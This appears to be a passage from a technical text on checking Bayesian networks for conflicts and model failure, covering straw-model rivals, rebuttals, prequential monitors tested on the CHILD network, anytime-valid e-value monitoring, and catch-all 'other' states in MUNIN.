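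The designer must choose the straw model before seeing the evidence. Someone who waits can always propose a rival that predicted exactly what happened, which Laskey called a "20-20 hindsight" model. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a sequence of a hundred tosses with ten tails is typical, yet a rival that predicted that exact sequence with certainty would score 47 bits. The score would be meaningless because nobody would have picked that rival in advance.

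### Choosing a rival

The limit on false alarms holds for any straw model, even a useless one. If the straw model is a copy of the assessed model, the score is always zero, so there are no false alarms but also no detections. A low score is therefore evidence that the assessed model is adequate only if the straw model would have fitted well had something gone wrong. Laskey advises modellers to think about how their model might fail and what its predictions would look like when it did, then build a simple straw model that captures the main features of those failures.

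The rival can be very crude. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators by Boris Ryabko and V. A. Monarev, who tried to compress the output with ordinary compression programs such as zip. Random bits hardly ever compress. In effect, zip gives a string a probability of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the compressed version in bits. If it shortens a string of 1,000 bits to 950, the score against the model of fair coin tosses is 50 bits. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the chance of compressing random data by more than 20 bits, with a code fixed in advance, is less than one in a million. So a score of 50 bits is overwhelming evidence that the output is not random, even though nobody supposes that the generator works the way zip does.

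Some failures cannot be detected with any rival. No probability exceeds one, so the score cannot exceed $\log_2(1/P^a(e))$, and evidence to which the assessed model assigns a high probability cannot produce a high score. For example, when a short circuit forces both sensors to read 1, the highest possible score is 1.1 bits, which comes from a rival that always predicts two 1s.

Designers who can imagine several kinds of failure can use several rivals at once. The sceptic divides the dollar among several tickets, and the total return is the weighted average of their ratios. Ramdas and colleagues note that the shares need not reflect how probable the sceptic thinks each rival is. The average has the same limit on false alarms as a single ratio. With ten equally weighted rivals, the score is at most 3.3 bits below the best rival's score. Using the highest of the ten scores instead would avoid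 this loss, but could produce up to ten times as many false alarms.

Averaging helps with the factory's four machines, where the conflict measure failed to detect the disagreement in one pair of sensors because the other three pairs agreed. Suppose we use four rivals instead. Each predicts that one particular pair will disagree and keeps the assessed model for the other machines. The rival for the faulty pair has a ratio of 10.5, and the other three have a ratio of zero because they predicted disagreements that did not occur. The average is 2.6, or 1.4 bits.

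The disagreement is now visible, but it is still weak evidence of a fault. With four machines, an alarm set at this score would go off in 33% of ordinary cases, because at least one pair disagrees that often. Someone who looked only at the faulty machine would have thought the evidence was stronger than it is.

The freedom to choose a straw model is also a weakness, because two engineers who choose differently can get different scores from the same readings without either making a mistake. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the evidence against a model depends partly on how the analyst bets.

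### Rebuttals

Modellers often know some of the ways a part of a model can fail. Laskey proposed recording this knowledge as *rebuttals*, each stating a condition under which one part of the model no longer applies. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and Laskey credits Marvin Cohen with bringing it into this kind of work.

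Toulmin thought that the traditional division of an argument into premises and a conclusion was too simple, and took the law as a better guide. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject, and the datum behind the claim is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which connects the two, is the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing for this warrant is the legislation on nationality. The rule has exceptions, called rebuttals, so the conclusion needs a qualifier such as "presumably". For example, Harry's parents might have been foreigners, or he might have become an American.

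*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes why Toulmin does not treat "his parents were not foreigners" as just another premise. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the facts about his parents only remove one possible objection to it. A program that treated every absent exception as a premise would have to check them all before it concluded anything. If it treats exceptions as rebuttals instead, it can reach its conclusion first and reconsider if one of them turns out to be true.

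Laskey used the same parts in a design for a system that builds Bayesian networks as it needs them. Each argument has a probability as its qualifier, a list of rebuttals, and pointers to the knowledge that serves as its warrant and backing. The pointers matter because the list of rebuttals cannot be complete, and they also determine how the system reaches each of Laskey's four levels of exception.

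| Level | Where the exception is | How the system can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | In the argument's list of rebuttals | Immediately, if it learns that the exception holds |
| Implicit | Considered while building the argument, but not listed | By going back to the knowledge behind the warrant |
| Background | Elsewhere in the knowledge base | By a wider search, starting from the backing |
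| Embedded | Not in the knowledge base | It cannot |

The household robot that suspected the maid of taking a necklace had listed two rebuttals: someone else had taken it, or the robot itself had misplaced it. It was confident in its own tidiness, so it pursued only the first, which led it to the children. The list shortened the search, but the robot's confidence could equally have led it to ignore the right explanation.

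Listing every exception would take too much computation, and Laskey accepted that a system would sometimes miss those it did not list, as people do. In the exact calculation, a true rebuttal means that the background assumptions $q$ have failed. But a system has to learn that the rebuttal is true, and checking even the listed rebuttals may take time or require another test.

### When other things are not equal

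A modeller can also attach a general rebuttal to a node, which means only that something has made the node's probability table inapplicable. Laskey called it *ceteris non paribus*, Latin for "other things not being equal". It can cover exceptions that nobody has listed, but the system needs some idea of what the evidence would look like if the rebuttal were true.

Laskey's answer is a straw model that cuts the node off from its parents. Let $x$ be a value of the node, $u$ a combination of values of its parents, and $t$ the statement that the general rebuttal is true. Normally the node's table gives $P^a(x \mid u)$. If $t$ is true, the straw model replaces this with $P^s(x \mid t)$, which is the same whatever the parents' values are, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The probability of the evidence is then

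$$P^s(e \mid t) = \sum_{x,u} P^a(e \mid x,u)\,P^s(x \mid t)\,P^a(u).$$

If we multiply and divide each term by $P^a(x \mid u)$, three of the factors combine into $P^a(e,x,u)$. Dividing by $P^a(e)$ gives the ratio that measures the evidence for the rebuttal:

$$\frac{P^s(e \mid t)}{P^a(e)} = \sum_{x,u} P^a(x,u \mid e)\,\frac{P^s(x \mid t)}{P^a(x \mid u)}.$$

The ratio is large when the evidence makes some combination of $x$ and $u$ probable although the node's table gives $x$ a very low probability given $u$. The formula is exact if this is the only rebuttal in the network, and a good approximation if there are others but all remain improbable.

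Suppose our machine has three sensors, each correct 95% of the time, and they read 1, 1 and 0. The posterior probability of overheating is 95%. Attach a general rebuttal to each sensor, and assume that a sensor whose table has failed reads 0 or 1 at random. For the third sensor, the ratio is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.5}{0.95} = 9.5.$$

For each of the other two it is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 1.0.$$

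The third sensor is therefore suspect. The conflict measure for all three readings is 2.4 bits, which shows that they disagree but not which sensor is faulty. With only two sensors, the rebuttals could not identify the faulty one either, because both have a ratio of 5.26. The independence model has the same ratio, since cutting either sensor off from the machine makes the two readings independent.

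The probability that a sensor has failed depends on both this ratio and how often sensors fail. If a sensor's table fails in one case in a thousand, a ratio of 9.5 raises the probability of failure to only about 1%. An ordinary error, which the sensor makes 5% of the time, remains a much better explanation. The ratio also depends on how faulty sensors are assumed to behave. If they always read 0 instead of reading at random, the ratio for the third sensor doubles to 19.

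Laskey noted that a system could represent every general rebuttal as an extra node, but that this would double the number of nodes in the network. The formula avoids the extra nodes, but it needs the joint posterior probability of each node and its parents for every combination of their values. A two-valued node with ten two-valued parents has 2,048 combinations. Some updating methods already keep track of these joint probabilities, but Laskey judged that evaluating the sum generally takes about as much work as representing the rebuttal explicitly.

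The suggested shortcut is to select in advance the combinations for which $P^s(x \mid t)$ is much larger than $P^a(x \mid u)$, and monitor only those. For a sensor on our machine, these are overheating with a reading of 0 and normal operation with a reading of 1. The system raises an alarm when either combination becomes probable. In a large table, this could avoid most of the work, but it could miss a conflict spread thinly over many unselected combinations.

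A recent statistical method searches for a faulty part of a model and describes the fault. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, start from node-splitting, which compares two copies of a node. They point out that node-splitting can locate a conflict without making clear what kind it is. They therefore add a parameter $\alpha$ that gradually moves the model towards a particular kind of departure, and calculate how fast the log probability of the data rises as $\alpha$ leaves its original value.

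Laskey's ratio fits this scheme neatly. If the expanded model is the mixture $(1-\alpha)P^a + \alpha P^s$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\big[(1-\alpha)P^a(e) + \alpha P^s(e)\big]\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \frac{P^s(e)}{P^a(e)} - 1.$$

A high ratio means even a small allowance for the rival would greatly improve the fit. Yang and colleagues found that their method detected inconsistencies between sources in simulated data, and they also applied it to a model of influenza severity. As with a straw model, someone must decide which kinds of departure to look for.

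### A rival built by a program

Laskey left the design of the straw model to the modeller. Kim and Valtorta wrote a program that derives one from the network itself. A person only has to mark which variables are targets, such as diseases, and which are evidence, such as symptoms. The program removes all the others, such as age and sex, and makes every target a parent of every piece of evidence, producing a two-layer network.

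The program builds the rival from the original network's probabilities. It keeps each target's overall probability but treats the targets as independent. It also keeps the probability of each finding for each combination of targets. The rival therefore preserves the network's information about the symptoms of each disease, but discards the circumstances that make some diseases more or less likely to occur together. If a conflict comes from an assumption about those circumstances, the rival should fit better than the original.

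Kim and Valtorta demonstrated this on a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer, with invented probabilities. In this network, breast cancer affects 44% of women and under 1% of men. Men are much more likely to drink alcohol, which raises the risk of liver cancer. The two cancers therefore occur together in only 2.8% of patients, compared with 4.9% if they were independent. A positive breast examination suggests breast cancer, diabetes suggests liver cancer, and a positive X-ray suggests either cancer.

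Recalculating the probabilities from their tables gives the following results for a patient with two or all three of these findings.

| | Breast examination and diabetes | Breast examination, diabetes and X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the assessed model | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Probability if the findings are independent | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Probability in the two-layer model | 0.062 | 0.055 |
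| Score of the independence model | 0.46 bits | −0.78 bits |
| Score of the two-layer model | 0.46 bits | 0.50 bits |

With two findings, comparison with either rival detects a mild conflict between a sign more typical of women and one more typical of men. When the X-ray is added, comparison with the independence model no longer detects this conflict. Either cancer can cause a positive X-ray, so it fits well with each of the other findings, and this agreement outweighs the conflict between them. The two-layer model also predicts a positive X-ray when a patient has cancer, so the X-ray does not favour the assessed model, and the score remains positive.

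The example shows that the independence model can miss a conflict that another simple rival finds, but the conflict is slight. At 0.50 bits, the limit on false alarms is 70%, which is almost no protection. The true rate is much lower, because only this combination of the three findings, out of eight, scores above 0.13 bits, and it occurs in 3.9% of patients when the model is correct. Zero would still be a poor threshold, because the score is positive in 55% of ordinary cases, including patients with no positive findings.

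The model also probably does cover this patient. It gives a 62% probability that the patient has both cancers, which is unusual but possible, mostly in women. Kim and Valtorta noted that a positive score shows only that the model's assumptions may not suit the case, not that the model is bad. They recommended testing the method on more realistic networks and finding out when the two-layer rival is better. They also left open how much computation building the rival takes. Each finding's table needs an entry for every combination of targets, so twenty diseases that are each present or absent would require more than a million entries per finding.

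The two-layer rival also misses conflicts that the independence model detects. Our machine with two sensors has one target, its true state, and no other variables to remove. The program would therefore reproduce the assessed model, and the score would be zero even when the sensors gave conflicting readings.

Averaging the two rivals' ratios gives 1.6 bits for the disagreeing sensors, which is still a usable signal. For the patient with three positive findings, it gives 0.00 bits, because averaging can lower the score by up to one bit and the conflict was only half a bit before averaging. A designer who wants to detect such faint conflicts has to keep the two scores separate and accept that the limit on false alarms doubles.

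## Monitoring predictions over many cases

A conflict of half a bit means little in one patient, but a program can add up such small signs over hundreds of patients. Some faults show up only this way. Suppose a program predicts that 10% of patients will have a certain side effect from a drug, and the true figure is 20%. Neither outcome would be surprising in a single patient. But after 100 patients, about 20 will have had the side effect instead of the predicted 10, which is more than three standard deviations too many.

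A monitor is a running score of how well a model, or one part of it, predicts successive cases. The monitors in this section follow the statistician Philip Dawid's *prequential* approach, which judges a model only by the forecasts it makes before each outcome is known.

### The logarithmic penalty

In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues build their monitors from a penalty for giving a low probability to something that then happens. If the model gave the outcome $y_i$ of case $i$ a probability of $p_i(y_i)$, the penalty is

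$$S_i = -\log p_i(y_i).$$

With natural logarithms, each side effect in the drug example adds 2.30 to the total $S$, and each case without one adds 0.11. The total over a run of cases is minus the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigned to the outcomes.

The penalty is a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) point out in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, a paper from 1989, that some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who thought rain 60% likely would minimise the expected penalty by announcing 100%.

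Even a perfect model accumulates penalties, so the total needs a yardstick. Before the outcome arrives, the model itself implies an expected value and a variance for the penalty:

$$E_i = -\sum_k p_i(k)\log p_i(k), \qquad V_i = \sum_k p_i(k)\,[\log p_i(k)]^2 - E_i^2,$$

where $k$ runs over the possible outcomes. The standardised score after $N$ cases is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N S_i - \sum_{i=1}^N E_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^N V_i}}.$$

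If the model is right, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution after many cases, so it lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the drug example, $E_i$ is 0.33 and $V_i$ is 0.43, and 20 side effects in 100 patients give a $Z$ of 3.3. The approximation is poor for short runs. If the first patient has the side effect, $Z$ is 3.0, even though that outcome has a 10% probability under the model.

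A large negative $Z$ also indicates a fault. It means that outcomes to which the model gave high probabilities happen more often than it predicted, so its probabilities are not extreme enough.

Some scores give an infinite penalty when an event assigned a probability of zero happens, and no later success can offset it. In the 1989 study, three heart specialists estimated nearly a thousand probabilities, and 74 of the 3,210 events to which they had given no chance happened. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull used a score based on squared errors, which stays finite, and suggested reading each zero as a range from 0 to 4%.

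### Tests with and without a rival

The $Z$ score is an absolute test, because it needs no other model. A relative test compares the total penalty $S$ with the total $S_{\text{ref}}$ that a reference model incurs on the same cases. The difference is the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the data:

$$S_{\text{ref}} - S = \log\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{reference})}.$$

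This is the comparison with a straw model again, added up over many cases and with the sign reversed.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives a coin exactly a 50% chance of heads, and 10,000 tosses produce 5,100 heads. That is two standard deviations above the expected number, so the absolute test rejects the model at the 5% level. The relative test compares it with a reference model in which every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 is equally probable. The reference model gave this result a probability of about 0.0001, while the fair model gave it about 0.0011, so the relative test favours the fair model by 11 to 1. Statisticians call this disagreement *Lindley's paradox*, after Dennis Lindley, who wrote about it in 1957. Both test results can be right, because the fair model predicted the number of heads poorly but the reference model predicted it worse. A model with a 51% chance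 of heads would have done better than both, but neither test is a way of finding such a model.

### The CHILD network

Spiegelhalter and colleagues tried their monitors on CHILD, a Bayesian network for diagnosing "blue" babies, newborns whose blood carries too little oxygen. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London receives such babies from other hospitals, and its doctors make a first diagnosis over the telephone so that treatment can begin before the journey. CHILD has 20 variables and covers six possible diseases, and an expert supplied 230 numbers for its probability tables. The test data came from 168 babies referred in 1988 and 1989.

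The expert gave a range with each probability, and the system converted the range into an imaginary sample of past cases. In the 1989 study, for example, specialists thought that 30% to 40% of babies with one heart defect would make a grunting noise. If this range is one standard error either side of 35%, it is equivalent to a sample of $0.35 \times 0.65/0.05^2 = 91$ babies, 32 of whom grunted. The next baby with the defect who grunts changes the estimate from 32/91 to 33/92. A wider range gives a smaller imaginary sample, so real cases outweigh it sooner.

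One row of CHILD's tables gives the probability of each disease for a baby who suffered birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. The expert was so unsure of these probabilities that they carried only as much weight as data from 4.25 imaginary babies.

| Disease | Expert's estimate | Expected among 31 babies | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent foetal circulation | 20% | 6.20 | 19 |
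| Transposition of the great arteries | 30% | 9.30 | 3 |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | 25% | 7.75 | 1 |
| Pulmonary atresia | 15% | 4.65 | 2 |
| Anomalous pulmonary veins | 5% | 1.55 | 0 |
| Lung disease | 5% | 1.55 | 6 |

The first baby with birth asphyxia had persistent foetal circulation, which the network had given a probability of 19.6%. The penalty was 1.628 against an expected 1.609, so $Z$ was 0.035. The second baby had a disease with a probability of less than 4%, so the penalty was 3.281 and $Z$ rose to 2.25. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say this disease was anomalous pulmonary veins, but their final count includes no baby with that condition. Lung disease started with the same probability and would have produced the same penalty.

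For the relative test, they used a reference model that began by treating the six diseases as equally likely and gave this starting point the weight of a single baby. The reference model was ahead at first, but after all 31 babies its total penalty was 43.8 and that of the expert's model was 42.8, a Bayes factor of 2.7 in the expert's favour. The expert had predicted six cases of persistent foetal circulation and there were nineteen, but this error counted for less because both models learned from every baby and the expert had claimed to know very little.

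A batch test looks at the final counts all at once. The usual chi-squared statistic adds up $(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2/\text{expected}$ over the six diseases. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report a value of 54.14, which would occur by chance about once in five billion times if the expert's percentages were exact. To allow for the ranges, they multiplied it by

$$\frac{4.25 + 1}{4.25 + 31} = 0.149,$$

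which reduced it to 8.07, with a p-value of 0.17. (The counts in the table actually give 52.4 and 7.8, which fit this p-value better, but the conclusion is the same.) The discounted test approximates Box's predictive check. It gives slight evidence against the expert, while the Bayes factor gives slight evidence in favour, so they cite the pair as an example of Lindley's paradox. Neither result is strong. The expert's percentages were bad, but the ranges around them were wide enough to make the error forgivable.

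### How learning hides an initial error

With learning switched on, the $Z$ score for birth asphyxia rose early and then settled near zero as the network adapted to the cases it processed, but with learning switched off it kept climbing. Other variables in the network showed the same pattern. The next table gives the final scores for CHILD's predictions of four variables before it used any evidence about the baby.

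| Variable | $Z$ with learning | $Z$ without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Birth asphyxia | 1.96 | 5.78 |
| Disease | 2.61 | 5.93 |
| Carbon dioxide report | −1.55 | −5.57 |
| Grunting report | −0.62 | −3.79 |

The scores with learning matter more for the next baby, because they describe the probabilities the network now uses, but they are misleading as a measure of how good the original knowledge was. An engineer who saw only the left-hand column would not suspect that the expert's opinion about grunting had been badly off, or think of rechecking the expert's other estimates that few cases had yet tested. Running a frozen copy of the network alongside the learning one keeps the original error visible.

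Learning also corrects only the numbers in the tables. If some of the 168 babies had had a seventh disease, learning would have adjusted the figures for the other six to fit those cases as closely as possible. The penalties might then have fallen even though the network still left out the seventh disease.

### Locating the fault

The birth asphyxia score is a *parent-child monitor*, which checks a single row of one node's table using only the cases in which the node's parents had the values for that row. CHILD had 21 of these monitors, and in three of them the reference model predicted better than the expert. The highest $Z$, 2.44, was for the expert's estimate that 70% of babies with lung disease would arrive with a report that they were sick, when only 6 of 16 did.

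A parent-child monitor requires the parents' values, and half of CHILD's variables, such as the mixing of blood inside the heart, did not appear in the data. A *node monitor* does not require them, because it scores the network's prediction for one variable regardless of how the network computed it. The unconditional version scores the prediction made before any evidence about the case, as in the table above, while the conditional version scores the prediction made from everything else known about the case.

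Comparing the two versions helps to separate wrong frequencies from wrong connections. If the network has the wrong frequencies for the diseases, its unconditional predictions of their symptoms will be worse, even if it describes each disease perfectly. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the top of the graph first. If a conditional score is still poor after that, a wrong connection is more likely to be the cause. In CHILD, the conditional scores for two oxygen measurements were −2.13 and −1.91, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues advised examining that part of the network carefully.

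A *global monitor* adds up the penalties for all the evidence in each case. Like the conflict measure, it takes almost no extra work. It cannot locate a fault, but it can be used to compare whole networks. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared CHILD with a naive network, in which every finding depends directly only on the disease. After only 11 babies, the data favoured CHILD by more than 100 to 1.

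All this concerns real babies, for whom nobody knows the correct model. *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems* (Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter, 1993) tested the monitors on simulated data and found that they could uncover errors in both the probabilities and the structure of the graph. Hidden variables make the task harder. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2000) studied networks that infer a student's unobservable skills from test answers. It tried measures of misfit for the whole network and for single observable nodes, and concluded more cautiously that they had potential for detecting errors in the hidden part.

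### Better predictions without better diagnoses

CHILD's advantage over the naive network largely disappeared when Spiegelhalter and colleagues counted how often the disease with the highest posterior probability was the true one.

| Model | Total penalty for the disease | Correct out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| CHILD, with learning | 156.3 | 110 |
| CHILD, without learning | 197.4 | 99 |
| Naive network, expert's probabilities | 172.4 | 113 |
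| Naive network, no expert input | 176.4 | 111 |

A simple algorithm that the hospital had already developed got 132 right. The hospital's doctors got 114, and the paediatricians who referred the babies got 76.

The difference between 110 and 113 is too small to mean much, but the difference between 110 and 132 is substantial. CHILD had the lowest penalty even for the disease itself. On average, it gave the true disease a higher probability than the naive network did, but it didn't rank it first more often. Raising the true disease's probability from 10% to 35% greatly reduces the penalty, but it doesn't change the diagnosis if another disease has 50%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that CHILD's cautious probabilities weakened the effect of the evidence, so rare diseases seldom ranked first. Its negative $Z$ scores were an earlier sign of the same caution.

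With more training, the network did better. In a separate test it diagnosed 64 of 87 babies correctly (74%), about the same as the simple algorithm. The first result still matters for anyone who relies on monitors, because a good score means that a model describes the data well compared with its rivals, while a hospital may care much more about a few decisions that depend on a small part of that description.

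### Monitors in later software

For many years, few people who built Bayesian networks checked them this way. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021) suggest in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* that one reason was a lack of software. Their free package, bnmonitor, calculates all the monitors above.

Leonelli and colleagues demonstrate the monitors on medical records of 392 women, from which a program had learned a network of nine variables. The unconditional monitor for the diabetes test stayed within bounds for about 300 cases and then rose above 1.96. The test result has two parents in the network, blood glucose and body mass index. Each is either low or high, so there are four parent-child monitors, one for each combination. Only the monitor for women with low glucose and a high body mass index showed a clear problem, which narrowed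 the search to one row of the probability table for the test result. The monitors do not show why this group was different, but Leonelli and colleagues mention a missing variable as one possibility.

Sometimes no choice of numbers in the network can fix a fault simply. Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, examined a study of children in Christchurch, New Zealand, that recorded each family's social background, economic status, number of stressful events and whether a child went into hospital. The monitors for stressful events were 2.95 and 2.45, and the poor fit came mainly from families with both low social and low economic status.

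A *chain event graph* can treat such a group separately. It starts from a tree of everything that can happen to a family and merges branches that share the same probabilities, so a variable can matter in some circumstances and not in others. The data were about 15 million times more probable under the best chain event graph than under the Bayesian network. But a finer monitor showed that this graph gave three groups of families the same chance of experiencing many stressful events, and that this chance was too high for families with both high social and high economic status.

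### Looking after every case

The ±1.96 threshold assumes a single check after a number of cases fixed in advance, but a monitor is useful because people check it continually. If they check a $Z$ score after each of 100 cases, a correct model's score will fall outside ±1.96 at least once about 37% of the time. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that someone who tests a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

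The theory of *e-values* removes this problem. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the model is right. The ratio of a rival's probability for an outcome to the model's, which the previous section described as the return on a sceptic's bet, is an e-value. If the sceptic stakes everything again on each new case, the wealth after $t$ cases is the product

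$$M_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_t.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a *test martingale* if it starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its present value when the model is right. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$:

$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

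This is the previous section's limit for evidence arriving piece by piece, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $2^K$. It covers the whole run because no stopping rule, such as quitting when the wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, can raise the average wealth above 1 in a game without an advantage. Statisticians call monitors with such a limit *anytime-valid*.

In the drug example, a sceptic who thinks the true rate is 20% doubles the wealth for every patient who has a side effect and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 for every patient who doesn't. After 20 side effects in 100 patients, the wealth is about 85, well past the threshold of 20 for a 5% limit. If the true rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.044 per patient, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. The wealth then typically takes about 67 patients to reach 20, whereas the $Z$ score typically passes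 1.96 after about 35. The sceptic needs more patients because the 5% limit on the wealth holds even if the results are checked at any time.

The sceptic does not need to guess the rate in advance, because a rival model can learn it from past cases, as long as it fixes each forecast before the outcome is known. CHILD's reference model worked this way. A sceptic who used it to bet against the expert's opinion about birth asphyxia would have gained at first but finished with 37 pence for every pound they started with. A rival fitted to the whole run afterwards would not give a valid e-value, even if its score looked similar. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that code lengths from data compression can also look like e-values without being valid ones.

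### Monitoring models in use

Farran's PITMonitor checks for changes in a model's *calibration*, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. For each case it records where the outcome fell within the predicted distribution, for example at the 30th percentile, and tests whether these positions have started to follow a new pattern. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated runs in which the data changed halfway through. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs, below its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases after an abrupt change, but 1,919 after one that began in a small part of the data and spread.

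An older detector, ADWIN, did better in this test, with false alarms in 0.9% of runs and delays of 27 and 115 cases. It has no guarantee for runs of unlimited length, but a user might reasonably prefer it. Four other common detectors, left at their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of runs.

PITMonitor tests only whether a model's errors have changed. It raises no alarm for a model that has been equally wrong since its first case, so it would be a poor way to catch an expert's initial mistake in a network like CHILD. It can also raise an alarm when a model's calibration improves.

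What a monitor scores matters as much as its guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves left or right along a line. Under its model, each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. An unmodelled wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the robot moves both ways equally often, it succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is the middle of the model's range. A penalty pooled over all moves therefore always looks normal, but scoring left and right moves separately reveals the wind's effect.

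A sceptic can bet only on the moves to the right, with a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 when such a move succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Even at the highest success rate the model allows, the average return is $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$, so the bet loses money on average if any version of the model is correct. With the wind blowing, the average return is 1.065, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. Kurečka and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models with such ranges, any monitor with a valid limit on false alarms can be matched by a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every run. In 925 tests, their betting monitor, which spreads its money over many bets, generally detected faults sooner than existing monitors. It also missed far fewer faults when it could use well-chosen features such as the robot's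 position.

Researchers have started to apply the method to AI agents. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The alarms test the hypothesis that the current run resembles successful ones. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the betting version gave false alarms on 9.7% of successful runs. It warned earlier than a conventional alarm but caught fewer failures.

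Real data may break the assumptions behind these guarantees. Many of the monitors assume that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached such a monitor to a program that continually corrects forecasts of things like electricity use and road traffic, and ran it 135 times on unaltered real data. If the scores had been exchangeable, a 5% limit on false alarms would have allowed alarms in at most about seven runs on average, but all 135 raised one.

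Some of those alarms may have been justified, since weather and traffic do change. Han and Qu therefore fed the same monitor artificial scores that were exchangeable, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 run out of 60. Then they gave the complete forecasting program artificial data that followed a fixed pattern with random noise, with no change to detect, and all 60 runs raised alarms. One likely contributor is that each forecast covered the next 96 time steps and the program advanced one step at a time, so successive cases shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. The program also kept adjusting itself in response to the errors the monitor was scoring. Han and Qu recommend running the whole system on data known to contain no change, and counting the alarms, before deploying such a monitor.

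## Giving the model an explicit "something else" option

The checks so far all score a model's predictions from outside. A modeller can instead allow for ignorance within the model, by adding an option for every explanation it doesn't list. A diagnostic program that covers diseases A, B and C would then also assign a probability to "some other disease", and update it by Bayes' rule as evidence came in. Philosophers call such an option a *catch-all hypothesis*.

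In the exact calculation, $\varepsilon$ is the catch-all's prior probability and $P^o(e)$ is the probability of the evidence under the catch-all. The modeller has to enter both before the program runs, which means estimating how probable the evidence would be in a case nobody had foreseen.

### MUNIN's "other" states

MUNIN is the muscle and nerve network in which the conflict measure later exposed a wrong amplitude. Its builders tried to include a "something else" option in the 1980s. Andreassen and colleagues (1987) wrote in *MUNIN* that the network could detect a situation outside the limits of its own knowledge. According to Jensen and colleagues, the builders attempted this by adding extra states and variables, all called "other".

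A model of Mr Holmes's burglar alarm could have both an "other" variable and an "other" state. The variable, with an arrow to the alarm, would cover lightning, floods and baseballs that break windows. The state, added to the Burglary variable, would cover the day when Holmes's mistress lets herself in and forgets the code that switches off the alarm.

An engineer can find out how often floods set off alarms and what a seismometer reads during a flood, but nobody can get such figures for "other" without knowing what it stands for. MUNIN's builders therefore fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the tables until "other" became probable when they thought it should. Jensen and colleagues mention a claim that this was fairly successful, but they considered it a serious problem that the numbers had no basis.

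Tuning the prior in this way sets how sensitive the alarm is, and the chosen prior may be far from the state's real frequency. For example, an engineer could add a third state, "other", to the model of the machine with two sensors, each correct 95% of the time. In this state the sensors always disagree, and the two ways of disagreeing are equally likely. If the machine is in this state one time in a thousand, the posterior probability of "other" when the sensors disagree is only about 1%. To raise it to 50%, the engineer has to enter a prior of 8.7%, which is 87 times the real frequency. The state would then work as a warning, but its probability would no longer have the same meaning as the others in the network.

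The likelihood matters even more than the prior. Suppose a patient has ten abnormal test results, and the listed diseases together give this set of results a probability of one in 100,000. Under "other", the modeller assumes that each test is independently abnormal with the same probability. The posterior probability of "other" is then as follows.

| Prior probability of "other" | 30% per test | 50% per test | 70% per test |
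|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 33% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 50% | 97% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 67% | 98% |

Quadrupling the prior raises the middle column from 33% to 67%. Raising the chance per test from 30% to 70% multiplies the likelihood by about 4,800, because the difference compounds over ten tests. This moves the program's probability of an unlisted disease from near 0% to near 100%, although any of the three columns would be easy to defend.

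Jensen and colleagues also objected that an "other" state evaluates the evidence only locally, whereas a conflict can involve findings scattered over the whole network. Combining the local signals into a global one would require drastically extending the network. The extra states also increase the computation. HUGIN stores a number for every combination of values in a cluster of variables, so adding an "other" state to each of ten two-valued variables in one cluster raises the count from 1,024 to 59,049. The technique is also hard to apply to a continuous variable, which has no list of states to extend.

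### Components that fail in an unlisted way

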